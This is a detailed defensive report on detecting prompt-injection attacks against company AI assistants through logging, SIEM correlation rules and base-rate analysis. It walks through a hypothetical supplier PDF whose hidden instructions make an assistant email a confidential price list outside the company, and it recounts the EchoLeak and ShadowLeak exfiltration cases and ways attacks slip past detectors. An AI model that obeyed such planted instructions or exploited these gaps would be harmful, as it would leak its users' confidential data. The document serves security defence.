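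Destination checks can also catch an injection that every text classifier missed. However the supplier words the hidden instructions, stealing the price list means sending it somewhere the supplier can read it, and the check flags any new domain. It gives no warning if the instructions use the supplier's usual address, which the company emails every week. If the supplier only wants the summary to claim that a competitor has raised its prices, there is no tool call to check.

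Checking every tool call adds little delay. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) timed a check that runs as a separate program before each call, using one core of an Apple laptop. The median delay was 67.6 milliseconds, and 5% of calls took at least 81.1 milliseconds. A repeat with 200 calls gave a median of 66.4 milliseconds. Almost all of the delay came from starting the program and exchanging messages with it, and the decision itself took less than about a millisecond. At that speed, the check would have added about 0.14 seconds in total to the supplier's two tool calls. These figures don't measure how many attacks the check would catch.

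### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a flaw that the security firm Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft products. An outsider could email an employee instructions meant for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved that email, the answer could include an image address containing internal data, and the employee's software would load that address automatically. According to Fortune (2025), the data at risk included emails, spreadsheets and chats. People call the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open a link, although they did have to use Copilot.

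*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the attack got past an injection classifier, a filter on links in answers, and a browser restriction on outside content. Aim discovered the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public on 11 June. The changes Reddy and Gujral describe include removing some links and images from outside content and, reportedly, an option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain contexts.

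Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system, but researchers carried out the theft as a demonstration. Microsoft told Fortune that no customers were affected, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists exploitation as "none" in its assessment in the vulnerability record kept by GCVE (2025).

The same record lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both organisations rated the flaw as exploitable without an account or any action by the user, and rated the loss of confidentiality as high. Microsoft's score is higher because it also counts a limited ability to alter data and effects beyond the vulnerable component. Microsoft classed the flaw as a failure to neutralise special elements in output that another component then uses, which places at least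 part of the fault in the output layer.

The most useful event would have been an answer containing an external image URL with a long, unfamiliar string, followed almost immediately by a request for that URL without the user clicking anything. Microsoft was in the best position to record the answer. A customer might have recorded the request on its own web proxy, but a list of contacted domains might not have looked suspicious, because the attack had already bypassed the restriction on external content.

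Sometimes the customer has no record of the data leaving. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a user's Gmail. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the request might not appear in the user's browser or the company's own monitoring. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. A company that connects a hosted agent to its mail should ask whether the provider will share a log of the addresses the agent contacts.

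### The agent's log and the operating system's record

An agent's log contains only the actions that its own software reports, and it can differ from the operating system's record even when nothing is wrong. An agent might log "ran the tests" as one action, while the operating system records a command shell, a programming-language interpreter, the test program and several helper processes.

The security vendor Sysdig claims that the kernel, the core of the operating system, records about seven processes for every action an agent logs (Help Net Security, *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*). Sysdig made the claim while launching a product that collects kernel records, and the announcement gives no sample size or method. The ratio is presumably much higher for a coding agent than for an assistant that reads files and sends mail. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't mean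 that agents hide six out of seven actions.

The better reason to keep both records is that an attacker who controls an agent may be able to falsify the agent's log, but would find it much harder to falsify a record kept outside it. Sysdig's chief technology officer, Loris Degioanni, says that a disagreement between an agent's report and its actions is itself a detection. For example, an agent might log that it read one file while the kernel recorded it opening forty. The announcement cites disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their agents had reached other companies' systems during evaluations.

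For the company's assistant, kernel records would add little. Sending an email may not start a new process, and the kernel would record only an encrypted connection to the mail server. The mail server's own log is a better independent record. Every few minutes, the company can match it against the assistant's log by message number and raise an alert if the server accepted a message from the assistant that is missing from the assistant's log. In the supplier's attack, the assistant should not have sent message m-6620, but it recorded its actions accurately. Both logs contain the message, so this comparison raises no alert.

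### What the output layer logs for the supplier's PDF

The assistant produces three outputs under trace t-5f90. The values are invented.

| Field | Open the price list | Send the email | Final summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:14:18 | 09:14:31 | 09:14:36 |
| Destination | The model's context | quotes@outside.example | Clerk's screen |
| Earlier mail to this domain | – | None in 12 months | – |
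| Data label, from the file store | Confidential | Confidential attachment, p-07 | – |
| User's rights | Sufficient | Sufficient | – |
| Approval | Not required | Not required | – |
| Harmful-content score (threshold 0.80) | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Keys or personal data found | – | None in the message text | None |
| Canary scan | – | Did not run | None found |
| Outside links or images | – | 0 | 0 |
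| Result | File opened | Mail server accepted, m-6620 | Delivered |

The canary scan is part of the attachment check, which did not run. The mail event still includes the confidential label because the label comes from the file store, not from a scan of the attachment.

The summary looks harmless on every measure, and so does the text of the email, which is only a greeting and the words "as requested". The only unusual values in the table are the new domain and the confidential attachment. Either could be innocent, since staff write to new suppliers and send confidential files to partners. Here, both appear in one event, 21 seconds after an outside PDF entered the same trace.

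## Correlation: combining the layers in the SIEM

By 09:14:36, the SIEM has events from all three layers for trace t-5f90, but none was serious enough to raise an alert on its own. Correlation searches for combinations of events that together justify an alert.

### The argument for monitoring the whole system

Zhang and colleagues make the general case for this kind of monitoring in four steps:

1. Every language-model application will eventually fail or let an attacker in, however good its model is.
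2. Guardrails judge individual steps and lack a view of the whole workflow.
3. Some attacks become visible only across several steps.
4. A company therefore needs monitoring that covers the whole workflow after deployment.

The claim about failure is based on an old principle of software engineering, that no complex system is free of defects, and on the argument that the randomness of language models rules out the formal guarantees available for some other software. This is hard to dispute for prompt injection, but it doesn't show how often failures happen or how much harm they do. The same principle implies that the SIEM has defects too.

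The claim about guardrails is only partly true. An injection classifier that reads one passage evaluates a single step, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some guardrails examine sequences of actions. A guardrail on the mail tool could easily look up which documents had entered the trace, though it would usually lack data from outside the application, such as whether the clerk's account had logged in from a new country an hour earlier.

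Zhang and colleagues illustrate how some attacks span several steps with a conversation that moves over three turns from a writing game to a request for attack code. This example is weaker than it looks, since a check on the last turn alone might catch the attack. Model extraction is a better example because it uses thousands of questions that are each unremarkable. The supplier's attack falls between the two, since the email looks slightly odd by itself and much more suspicious next to the PDF. These examples don't show what share of attacks a company would miss without correlation.

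Zhang and colleagues conclude that monitoring is "indispensable". They argue that the alternatives are insufficient: red teaming (hiring people to attack the system) happens only occasionally and covers only attacks that the testers think of, guardrails are too local, and no amount of training makes a model perfect. They list over-privileged tools among the threats but do not consider whether tighter permissions would do more good than more logging.

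In the running example, tighter permissions would protect the price list better than a correlation rule, which would report the theft only after it happened. If the assistant had been able to email only domains that the company had written to before, the price list would have stayed inside the company whether or not anyone read the logs. The company should therefore add the easy restrictions first.

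Monitoring is still useful for the risks those restrictions leave open. The purchasing department may need the assistant to write to new suppliers, an administrator may widen a permission by mistake, and an injection that only falsifies a summary needs no special permission. Logs can also help the company tighten permissions. If a year of events shows that the assistant never emailed a new domain for the sales team, the company can remove that ability from sales without disrupting anyone's work.

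### Four types of rule

| Type | Fires when | Example | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A count or amount passes a fixed limit within a set time | More than 50 requests in an hour | A busy day before a deadline |
| Sequence | Linked events happen in a given order | Outside document, confidential file, email to a new domain | A genuine reply to a new supplier |
| Deviation from a baseline | A value is far from what is normal for that user or application | A session with ten times the usual share of refusals | A new model version that refuses more |
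| Join | Assistant events match a condition in identity or network data | A confidential file opened minutes after a login from a new country | A clerk on a business trip |

Threshold rules are the easiest to write and work from the first day. A baseline rule needs history, and it usually measures distance in standard deviations. If *x* is the new value, *μ* the normal average and *σ* the standard deviation, the distance is

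*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Suppose the assistant normally refuses 2% of the requests in a session, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A session with 4 refusals in 20 requests has a refusal rate of 20%, so *z* = 6, which deserves attention. A session with one refusal in two requests has a rate of 50%, so *z* = 16, but the clerk may just have worded a question badly. The rule should therefore ignore sessions with only a few requests.

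The main reason to send these events to a SIEM is to join them with the login and network data already there. Joins can also expose an assistant that sends no logs. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a detector for AI agents that staff run without permission. It combines several weak signs on a Windows computer, such as running programs, open connections and recent DNS lookups, to work out which software is contacting which remote service. It can therefore look for well-known products and also for short scripts that call a model directly, which would never appear in the company's gateway logs.

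### A rule for the supplier's attack

The following sequence rule, in pseudocode, uses the trace identifier to link the three events that matter.

```
RULE: outside document, confidential file, mail to a new domain

FOR EACH trace_id, FIND within 10 minutes, in this order:

  A. a document enters the context
       source = external

  B. the assistant opens a file
       data_label = confidential

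  C. the assistant calls the mail tool
       recipient_domain is not the company's own
       AND the company sent no mail to recipient_domain
           in the 12 months before A

THEN raise an alert
  severity = high     if the mail server accepted the message
             medium   if the mail server refused it
  include    user, session, document A and its hash, file B,
             recipient and message number from C
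```

In trace t-5f90, the PDF q-311 matches A at 09:14:10, the price list p-07 matches B at 09:14:18, and the email to quotes@outside.example matches C at 09:14:31. The mail server accepted the message, so the alert has high severity.

Like the destination check, the rule does not depend on the wording of the hidden instructions. It also does not require an attachment, because the assistant could have pasted the prices into the message. The 12-month period has to end before A. If it ended when the rule ran, the search would find the email that carried the stolen price list, so the domain would count as one the company had written to before, and the rule would raise no alert.

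Each condition keeps the rule from firing on a lot of ordinary work. Without A, it would fire whenever someone used the assistant to send a confidential file to a new partner. Without B, it would fire on first replies to new suppliers. Without C, it would fire whenever staff compared a quotation with the price list, which they do all day.

Some harmless requests still match all three conditions. A clerk might ask the assistant to compare a new supplier's first quotation with the price list and then email the supplier a question about delivery. An analyst can tell this apart from the attack by reading the clerk's prompt, which contains the request for an email. If the software labels each request when it arrives, the rule could also use the label, since a request for a summary should almost never lead to an email.

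The rule depends on complete logs. If the mail tool logs nothing, the SIEM has to take event C from the mail server's log and match it by the clerk's address and the time, which is less reliable than matching by trace identifier. The rule also fails if the assistant saves the supplier's instructions to memory and follows them during a later request, which has a different trace identifier. Grouping events by user over a whole day would catch that case but would also match much more harmless activity, and an attack spread over a longer period than the chosen window would still get through.

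Timing is a bigger limitation. Many SIEM rules run on a schedule, and one that runs every five minutes could raise this alert almost five minutes after the email was sent. To stop the email, the client has to check the same three conditions before it runs the mail call. The application already has A and B, so it needs only a list of known domains from the mail logs. A company that trusts the rule should use it as a guardrail and keep the SIEM version in case the guardrail fails.

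### Detections from Elastic and Splunk

The example queries for language-model logs in Ayenson's post for Elastic are experiments rather than a finished set of rules, and none of them would detect the supplier's attack.

| Elastic example | Type | Why it misses the supplier's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases about credentials, or a stock refusal in the answer | Match on one event | Neither appears |
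| Two or more such events in a day | Threshold | Neither appears |
| More than 50 requests and more than 10 different prompts in an hour | Threshold | The clerk sent one prompt |
| Two or more answers containing web-page scripts in a day | Threshold | The answer is plain text |
| A suspicious topic or filter violation, plus a sensitivity score above 0.5 | Combination within a day | Nothing flagged the text |

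Ayenson calls the phrase match "very brittle". The last query aims to catch conversations that escalate gradually, but it groups a day's events without checking their order, and a single event is enough to trigger it. It also relies on a score from an outside tool, although Ayenson says the tool's verdict on the example conversation was inaccurate. The post mentions EQL, an Elastic query language that supports sequences, for tracking behaviour over several events. EQL would suit the price-list rule.

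The thresholds also apply per connection, and if 200 employees share one, 50 requests an hour is a quiet morning.

Splunk's add-on for gateway logs labels events that involve errors, high token use, work outside office hours or repeated attempts. Soto says Splunk's correlation searches can combine the user, the model exchange, the chosen tool and the resulting action into one timeline. His list of things to look for includes attempts to move retrieved information into outside services, which fits the supplier's attack. The company would still have to add the source of each document and the list of known domains. Splunk also publishes groups of detections for particular products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude on AWS Bedrock. Soto gives no detection rates for any of this.

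### An experiment with rules and an anomaly detector

Alshammari and Alsaleh also used their Phi-3 Mini gateway to measure what correlation adds. They sent its logs to Elastic's SIEM and tested three configurations: a keyword filter alone, the filter plus four correlation rules, and the filter and rules plus an anomaly detector.

The rules looked at windows of 60 seconds.

| Rule | Fires when | Additional attacks caught |
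|---|---|---|
| Keyword burst | A session contains more than three phrases that try to override instructions | 28 |
| Refusal deviation | A session's refusal rate is more than two standard deviations from normal | 41 |
| Token spike | The token count exceeds 1.5 times the recent median | 7 |
| Provenance anomaly | A high-risk source appears in more than two sessions | 5 |

The anomaly detector was a one-class support vector machine, which learns only from normal examples. It treats each exchange as a point, draws a boundary around the region where the normal points lie, and counts any point outside it as an anomaly. Each point had seven coordinates: token count, response entropy, refusal, latency, keyword matches, another classifier's score and a risk score. Alshammari and Alsaleh standardised each coordinate with the same *z* formula so that a latency of several thousand milliseconds did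 not outweigh a refusal recorded as 0 or 1.

They trained the detector on 1,200 harmless exchanges and set it to expect about 5% of them to be unusual. They then used only harmless data to choose an alert threshold meant to keep the false positive rate at or below 15%. The final test had 900 malicious and 200 harmless prompts, none of which were used for training.

| Configuration | Attacks caught, of 900 | Harmless prompts flagged, of 200 | Recall | False positive rate | Mean time to detection |
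|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 486 | 6 | 54% | 3% | – |
| Filter and rules | 567 | 14 | 63% | 7% | 4.1 seconds |
| Filter, rules and anomaly detector | 729 | 22 | 81% | 11% | 2.3 seconds |

The figure of 14 comes from the reported precision of 97.6% and agrees with the 7% false positive rate.

Among the prompts that passed the keyword filter, the rules caught 20% of the attacks and flagged 4% of the harmless prompts. The anomaly detector then caught 49% of the remaining attacks and flagged about 4% of the remaining harmless prompts. On this test, it added about twice as many detections as the rules, with about the same number of false alarms.

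The average detection time fell because the anomaly detector scores each exchange immediately, while the rules may not fire until a pattern develops. The email went out twelve seconds after the price list entered the model's context. An alert after 2.3 seconds could, in principle, have come before then, but only an automated response could have acted in the time left.

Alshammari and Alsaleh say that operators see alerts only when several layers agree, but their detection count rises as layers are added, and requiring agreement would reduce it. The 81% recall counts attacks flagged by any layer. Reserving the most urgent alerts for cases where the rules and the anomaly detector agree would leave fewer than 729, but they do not give that number.

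### Problems with the experiment

Alshammari and Alsaleh acknowledge some of these limits. They used one small model, and their thresholds may not suit a larger one. They did not test attackers who adapt to the detector. Their 200 harmless prompts came from a single public collection, and an 11% false positive rate would in any case be far too high for most live traffic.

It is also unclear how the testers grouped the prompts into sessions. The test set consists of individual prompts, but three of the rules' conditions refer to sessions. If the testers sent ten attacks in one session and the model refused four, the refusal rule would probably fire. If they sent the same attacks in ten sessions, each session would have a refusal rate of 0% or 100%. The rule's 41 detections might therefore depend as much on how the testers arranged the prompts as on how real attackers behave.

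The reported attack success rates raise a more serious doubt. Alshammari and Alsaleh define success as the share of malicious prompts that produced a harmful answer, and say they examined the answers to assess it. They report success rates of 46%, 37% and 19% for the three configurations, which are exactly the shares of attacks that each configuration missed (414, 333 and 171 out of 900).

The success rates look like recall subtracted from 100%, so they should not count as separate evidence that the system prevented harm. If they had been measured separately, the number of harmful answers would have had to match the number of missed attacks by chance in all three configurations. That is very unlikely, because harmful answers depend on what the model refuses, while missed attacks depend on what the detectors flag. The telemetry was also designed to observe exchanges without changing the answers,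 so an alert alone would not have prevented a harmful answer.

The malicious prompts are also hard to match to their stated source. Alshammari and Alsaleh say they took them from CySecBench and divided them equally into five types: direct injection, indirect injection, disguised text, attempts to override the system's instructions, and role-play. But *CySecBench* (Wahréus, Hussain and Papadimitratos, 2025) describes a dataset of 12,662 requests for help with cyberattacks in ten categories, such as cloud, malware and network attacks. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen such collections, also describes ten categories of attack and explains that language models generated and filtered the prompts.

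None of the five types appears among those categories. Wahréus and colleagues distinguish their dataset from collections of prompt injections because they wanted plain requests that did not already contain a trick. CySecBench also has no retrieved documents in which to hide an indirect injection. Alshammari and Alsaleh may have rewritten the prompts to create the five types, but they don't say so. If they did not, the experiment would mainly measure how well the system detects people asking for help with hacking, which is a different problem from the one posed by the supplier's PDF.

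Even if the labels are accurate, the experiment gives little reason to think the system would catch that PDF. About 87 of the 414 attacks that the keyword filter missed (21%) were indirect injections. The provenance rule, which Alshammari and Alsaleh designed for these attacks, caught five, although the other detectors may have caught more. The rule fires only when a risky source appears in more than two sessions within a minute, and only one clerk opened the supplier's quotation.

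### Other tests of detection through a SIEM

Maiorano (2026), in *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule*, tested simpler rules in a live SIEM. His software turns each simulated attack that succeeded against a test application into a rule in Sigma, a format that software can convert for different SIEMs. Each rule refers to the attack it came from, so an analyst can check why the rule exists. The rules examine one prompt at a time, so the work tested detection through a SIEM but not correlation.

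Maiorano tried them on plain harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and on a small set of harmless prompts.

| Version of the rules | AdvBench requests flagged | HarmBench requests flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak phrases only, simulated logs | 0 of 50 | – | – |
| Added harmful terms and patterns, simulated logs | 30 of 50 | – | – |
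| Same improved rules, live OpenSearch SIEM | 15 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 2 of 26 |

The zero is another reason to doubt Alshammari and Alsaleh's test. Their keyword filter caught 54% of the prompts, but a filter for phrases such as "ignore instructions" should have caught almost none if the prompts were plain requests like CySecBench's. Either their filter also contained many words about hacking, or they had changed the prompts.

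Detections fell by half when Maiorano moved the improved rules from simulated logs to a real SIEM. The SIEM's search was case-sensitive, unlike the simulation's, and that may explain more of the drop than the conversion problem Maiorano blames. He had to remove a symbol that marks the edge of a word because the SIEM rejected it, but removing it should make a pattern match more text.

Maiorano's rules for attacks on websites raised no false alarms on 50 harmless web requests, but he explains that a similar fault, introduced by the conversion, had left them unable to match the field they searched. A company should therefore test every converted rule on an event that ought to trigger it.

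*ADR* (2026) describes a system closer to the price-list rule. Its sensor on staff computers records prompts, reasoning, tool calls and the context around them as one causal chain, the kind of record a sequence rule requires. Its developers also built a benchmark meant to reflect how rare attacks are in a real company, which neither Alshammari and Alsaleh nor Maiorano tried to do.

### Routing the alert

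In Alshammari and Alsaleh's design, each rule assigns an alert low, medium or high severity, and the anomaly detector assigns medium or high. If a rule and the detector both fire, the severity becomes high. High-severity alerts go straight to the SOC's dashboard, while analysts review medium-severity alerts in a daily batch.

An alert's severity should depend on the possible harm as well as on whether detectors agree. In the supplier's attack, the price-list rule fires, but an anomaly detector probably would not, because the model's behaviour was normal. If high severity required agreement, this attack would probably be rated too low. A confidential file that has already reached an unknown address deserves immediate attention even if only one rule detected it.

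Zhang and colleagues want each serious alert to lead to a report that traces the incident to its cause. For trace t-5f90, that report would start with the clerk's request, then cover the PDF, the price list and message m-6620 in order. If ten colleagues open the same PDF, the SIEM should group the alerts by the document's hash so that the SOC investigates them as one incident.

### Automated responses

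Alshammari and Alsaleh suggest using existing SOAR playbooks to block a user, isolate a session or disable an access key. Zhang and colleagues add disabling a vulnerable interface, filtering queries and returning to an earlier version of the model. The right response depends on what the attacker controls.

| Action | What it prevents | Cost if the alert is false |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend session s-8821 | More tool calls in the same conversation | The clerk starts again |
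| Quarantine the PDF | Other assistants reading it | One quotation arrives late |
| Block the outside domain | A second email to the same place | A new supplier gets no replies |
| Disable the assistant's mail tool | Further theft by email through the assistant | Staff send their own mail |
| Revoke the application's model key | Use of a stolen key | The assistant stops for everyone |
| Lock the clerk's account | Use of a stolen login | She cannot work |

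The company can safely automate suspending the session and quarantining the PDF, because a mistake does little harm and an analyst can easily reverse it. Revoking the key or locking the account would not help here, since nobody stole either. Automatic account locks also give attackers a way to lock out legitimate users. A supplier could lock out the whole purchasing department by sending a document that triggers the rule for everyone who opens it.

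None of these actions brings back message m-6620. Someone still has to tell the sales team that the supplier may have the current prices.

### A trial period without blocking

Alshammari and Alsaleh recommend introducing the system over eight weeks. In the first week, the system only records traffic. The company adjusts the rules during weeks two and three, and lets them block high-confidence detections from week four. In weeks five and six, it trains the anomaly detector on its own harmless exchanges and lets it raise alerts without blocking. In the last two weeks, the detector blocks a gradually increasing share of the exchanges it flags.

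The order is sensible, but eight weeks may be too short for a purchasing department. If the trial ends in November, it will miss the year-end rush, when staff may contact more new suppliers than usual. The company should also start blocking only when analysts have reviewed enough alerts to know how often each rule would interrupt legitimate work, not on a set date.

A trial with few alerts shows that a rule raises few false alarms, but not that it catches attacks, because there may not have been any. The company should therefore stage its own attack. It can put a PDF with hidden instructions in the supplier folder, give the assistant a fake confidential file, and use an outside address it controls. If the assistant ignores the instructions, testers can make the same tool calls themselves to check that all three events reach the SIEM and the alert reaches an analyst.

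The company should repeat this test after the trial. Alshammari and Alsaleh suggest reviewing the rules twice a year and considering whether to retire or adjust any that catch fewer than five real attacks a month. That threshold may suit a rule for repeated jailbreak attempts on a public chatbot, but the price-list rule would fall below it unless suppliers tried to steal the list more than once a week. Because that attack is rare and expensive, it would be better to keep the rule as long as it still catches the staged PDF and its false alarms take little of the SOC's time.

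## False alarms and the base rate

A rule takes more of the SOC's time the more often it fires on harmless events. At most companies, harmless events vastly outnumber attacks, so even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. A detector that does very well in a test can therefore be useless in production.

### From recall to precision

Suppose an application handles *N* events and a share *p* of them are attacks. This share is the base rate. A detector with recall *r* flags *rpN* attacks. If its false positive rate is *f*, it also flags *f*(1 − *p*)*N* harmless events. Precision is the share of flagged events that are attacks:

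precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

*N* cancels out, so more traffic means more alerts but the same precision.

People tend to leave out *p* when they guess this number. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the mistake with a 99% accurate test for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

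Axelsson then applied the formula to a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, 66% of its alarms would be real. Catching only 70% of intrusions would lower that share to 58%, but raising one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events would lower it to about 2%, even if the detector still caught every intrusion. He concluded that the false alarm rate limits how well intrusion detection can work.

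He found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so he drew on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and ships. Those studies suggested that most people lose faith in a system by the time half its alarms are false.

Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers write more logs while attacks probably don't increase at the same pace. Language-model applications add to the problem, since one request can produce eight or more events. On 10,000 harmless requests with eight events each, a detector that flags 1% of requests raises about 100 false alarms, while one that flags 1% of events raises about 800. Vendors can advertise either detector as having a 1% false positive rate.

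### The SIEM experiment at a realistic base rate

The full system that Alshammari and Alsaleh tested, with a keyword filter, SIEM rules and an anomaly detector, had a recall of 0.81 and a false positive rate of 0.11. Its precision was 97.1% in their test, where 900 of the 1,100 prompts were attacks, but they warn against using that figure as an estimate for production traffic. The table applies the same recall and false positive rate to 10,000 queries at different base rates.

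| Share of queries that are attacks | Attacks | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81.8% (the test) | 8,182 | 6,627 | 200 | 97.1% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 810 | 990 | 45% |
| 1% | 100 | 81 | 1,089 | 6.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 1,099 | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.8 | 1,100 | 0.07% |

The assumed rate of one attack in 1,000 queries is probably too high for an internal assistant. Even at that rate, an analyst would have to read about 137 alerts to find each real attack.

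Alshammari and Alsaleh underestimate the false-alarm workload at 10,000 queries a day by a factor of about 300. They calculate "110 spurious alerts per month", but 11 per cent of roughly 10,000 harmless queries is about 1,100 false alarms a day, or 33,000 a month. At the 15 minutes they allow to review each one, the SOC would need about 275 analyst hours a day, compared with the 27.5 hours a month they expected.

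That is 34 people working eight-hour shifts. The most common size for a fully staffed SOC is two to ten people, according to *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), conducted for the security training organisation SANS. Ten analysts all working on the same day, on nothing but alerts, would have a little over four minutes for each one.

The case for deploying the system rests on this error. Alshammari and Alsaleh weigh their 27.5 hours of review time against a breach costing $500,000 to $2 million and conclude strongly in favour of deployment. At a hypothetical $50 an hour, the corrected review time costs about $412,500 a month, so the system would have to prevent a $500,000 breach almost every month to cover that cost.

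The paper also compares the anomaly detector's 162 extra detections with the 110 false alarms, but those detections came from 900 test attacks. At ten attacks a day, the detector would add about 54 detections and about 12,000 false alarms a month.

Their tuning plans would not fix this. They expect the false positive rate to fall to 5–7% within 30 days, which still means 500 to 700 false alarms a day. They also advise adjusting the thresholds if the rate stays below 5%, because the system may then be suppressing too much. But with one attack in 1,000 and the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.08% for half the alerts to be real, so an operator who followed this advice would treat a usable system as faulty.

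A test with 200 harmless prompts can't show that a detector's false alarm rate is anywhere near 0.08%. Even if the detector raised no false alarms on those prompts, its true rate could still be about 1.5%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.08%, testers would need about 3,700 harmless prompts without a false alarm. The small sample also makes the 11% rate uncertain, with a plausible range of roughly 7% to 16%, but the conclusion is the same at either end.

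### What the extra layers did to each alert

Detectors are easier to compare when the formula is written in terms of odds. The odds that an alert is real equal the odds of an attack before the alert multiplied by *r*/*f*, so this ratio measures how strong the evidence from an alert is. At one attack in 1,000, the odds start at 1 to 999, and a detector with an *r*/*f* of 18 raises them to 18 to 999.

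The table applies it to the experiment's three configurations, again with 10,000 queries and ten attacks a day.

| Configuration | *r*/*f* | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 18 | 5.4 | 300 | 1.8% |
| Filter and rules | 9 | 6.3 | 699 | 0.9% |
| Filter, rules and anomaly detector | 7.4 | 8.1 | 1,099 | 0.7% |

Each layer raised recall but lowered the share of alerts that were real. The rules added about 400 alerts a day, about one of them real. The anomaly detector added about 400 more, about two of them real.

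In Alshammari and Alsaleh's test, precision fell from 98.8% after the first layer to 97.6% after the second and 97.1% after the third. They nevertheless cite these figures as evidence that layering reduces the burden of false positives. The drop was small only because the test had so few harmless prompts that could be wrongly flagged.

The claim seems to confuse alerting when any layer fires, which can add false alarms but not remove them, with giving top priority only when a rule and the anomaly detector agree, which filters out false alarms but also real attacks. In the published counts, the first two layers flagged 567 attacks and 14 harmless prompts, so recall for top-priority alerts cannot exceed 63%, and their false positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 7%.

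If analysts also read every lower-priority alert, they do as much work as before. If they don't, the company can't count the attacks in the alerts they skip toward its 81% recall.

### Alerting on either detector, or on both

Suppose two detectors each have a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.01, and that their results are independent among attacks and among benign events. Within either group, one detector flagging an event doesn't change the chance that the other will.

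If the SOC gets an alert when either one fires, an attack goes undetected only if both miss it. Recall is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and the false positive rate is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. If the SOC gets an alert only when both fire, recall is 0.8² = 0.64 and the false positive rate is 0.01² = 0.0001. These calculations assume independence, and the last row of the table shows the result without that assumption.

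| Alert when | Recall | False positive rate | True alerts per 10,000 events | False alerts | Precision at *p* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector fires, no second detector | 0.80 | 1% | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| Either fires | 0.96 | 1.99% | 9.6 | 199 | 5% |
| Both fire, independent | 0.64 | 0.01% | 6.4 | 1 | 86% |
| Both fire, not independent | 0.72 | 0.3% | 7.2 | 30 | 19% |

If the detectors were independent, the 86% precision from requiring both to fire would seem well worth missing more than a third of the attacks. But real detectors are not independent. Two injection classifiers have often been trained on similar examples, and they process the same text, so both can flag a staff policy full of commands or miss an attack written in plain, polite sentences.

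In the last row, the second detector flags 30% of the first detector's false alarms and 90% of the attacks the first detector catches. This dependence lowers precision from 86% to 19%, because the higher figure relied on shared false alarms being extremely rare.

Detectors that check different things should make fewer of the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues saw this when they combined a probe with an external classifier. The mistakes of a text classifier and a check of the mail logs should overlap even less, but a company has to measure the overlap on its own traffic because neither vendor can know it.

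The price-list rule requires three conditions, so it is a stricter version of alerting on both. Suppose that of 10,000 daily requests, 5% bring in an outside document, 10% open a confidential file and 1% send mail to a new domain. If these were independent, harmless requests would match all three about once every two days.

The rule's conditions aren't independent, because a clerk usually writes to a new domain when a new supplier has just sent a quotation. If 60% of the emails to new domains follow an outside document, and a fifth of those also involve a confidential file, the rule fires 12 times a day.

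With one real theft a year, that is 4,380 false alarms for each true one, a precision of about 0.02%. The SOC could still handle twelve alerts a day, which take three hours at 15 minutes each, and much less if the analyst only has to check whether the clerk asked for an email. Low precision alone is a poor reason to delete a rule. But an analyst who has dismissed 4,000 of these alerts probably won't read the next one carefully, so the rule should also check how the software labelled the request before raising an alert.

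### How analysts cope

Security analysts were dealing with frequent false alarms long before they had language models to monitor. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21 from seven SOCs. The 99% in the title comes from a remark by one lead analyst and is not a measurement. Of the 20 survey respondents, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed.

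The interviews showed that many of these alarms were "benign triggers", in which the rule works as designed but the cause is legitimate. One customer sold a type of table whose name matched a database command, so every sale set off an SQL injection alarm. In another case, the SOC investigated a flood of strange network traffic that came from a new security tool. Neither the analysts nor the networking team sitting next to them knew about the tool.

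Some alerts from the price-list rule would be benign triggers too. A more accurate injection classifier won't remove them, because the rule correctly detected an outside document, a confidential file and a new domain. Analysts need to know more about the business, such as which new suppliers the purchasing department expects to hear from this week.

For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million network alerts, or about 79,000 a day, between 2018 and 2022 from the SOC that protects a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. Yang's (2024) slides for the study list 227 reports of true attacks there from 2002 to 2022, an average of about 11 a year. Dividing one total by the other would be misleading because the periods differ, but the yearly average gives some idea of how rare successful attacks were.

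False positives remain a problem in more recent surveys. Lemon (2025), in *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey*, calls them the leading operational burden. The survey's industry breakdown suggests a sample of roughly 300 people. Only 13% had fully automated their response to threats, down from 16% a year earlier, and Lemon thinks caution about false positives is a likely reason.

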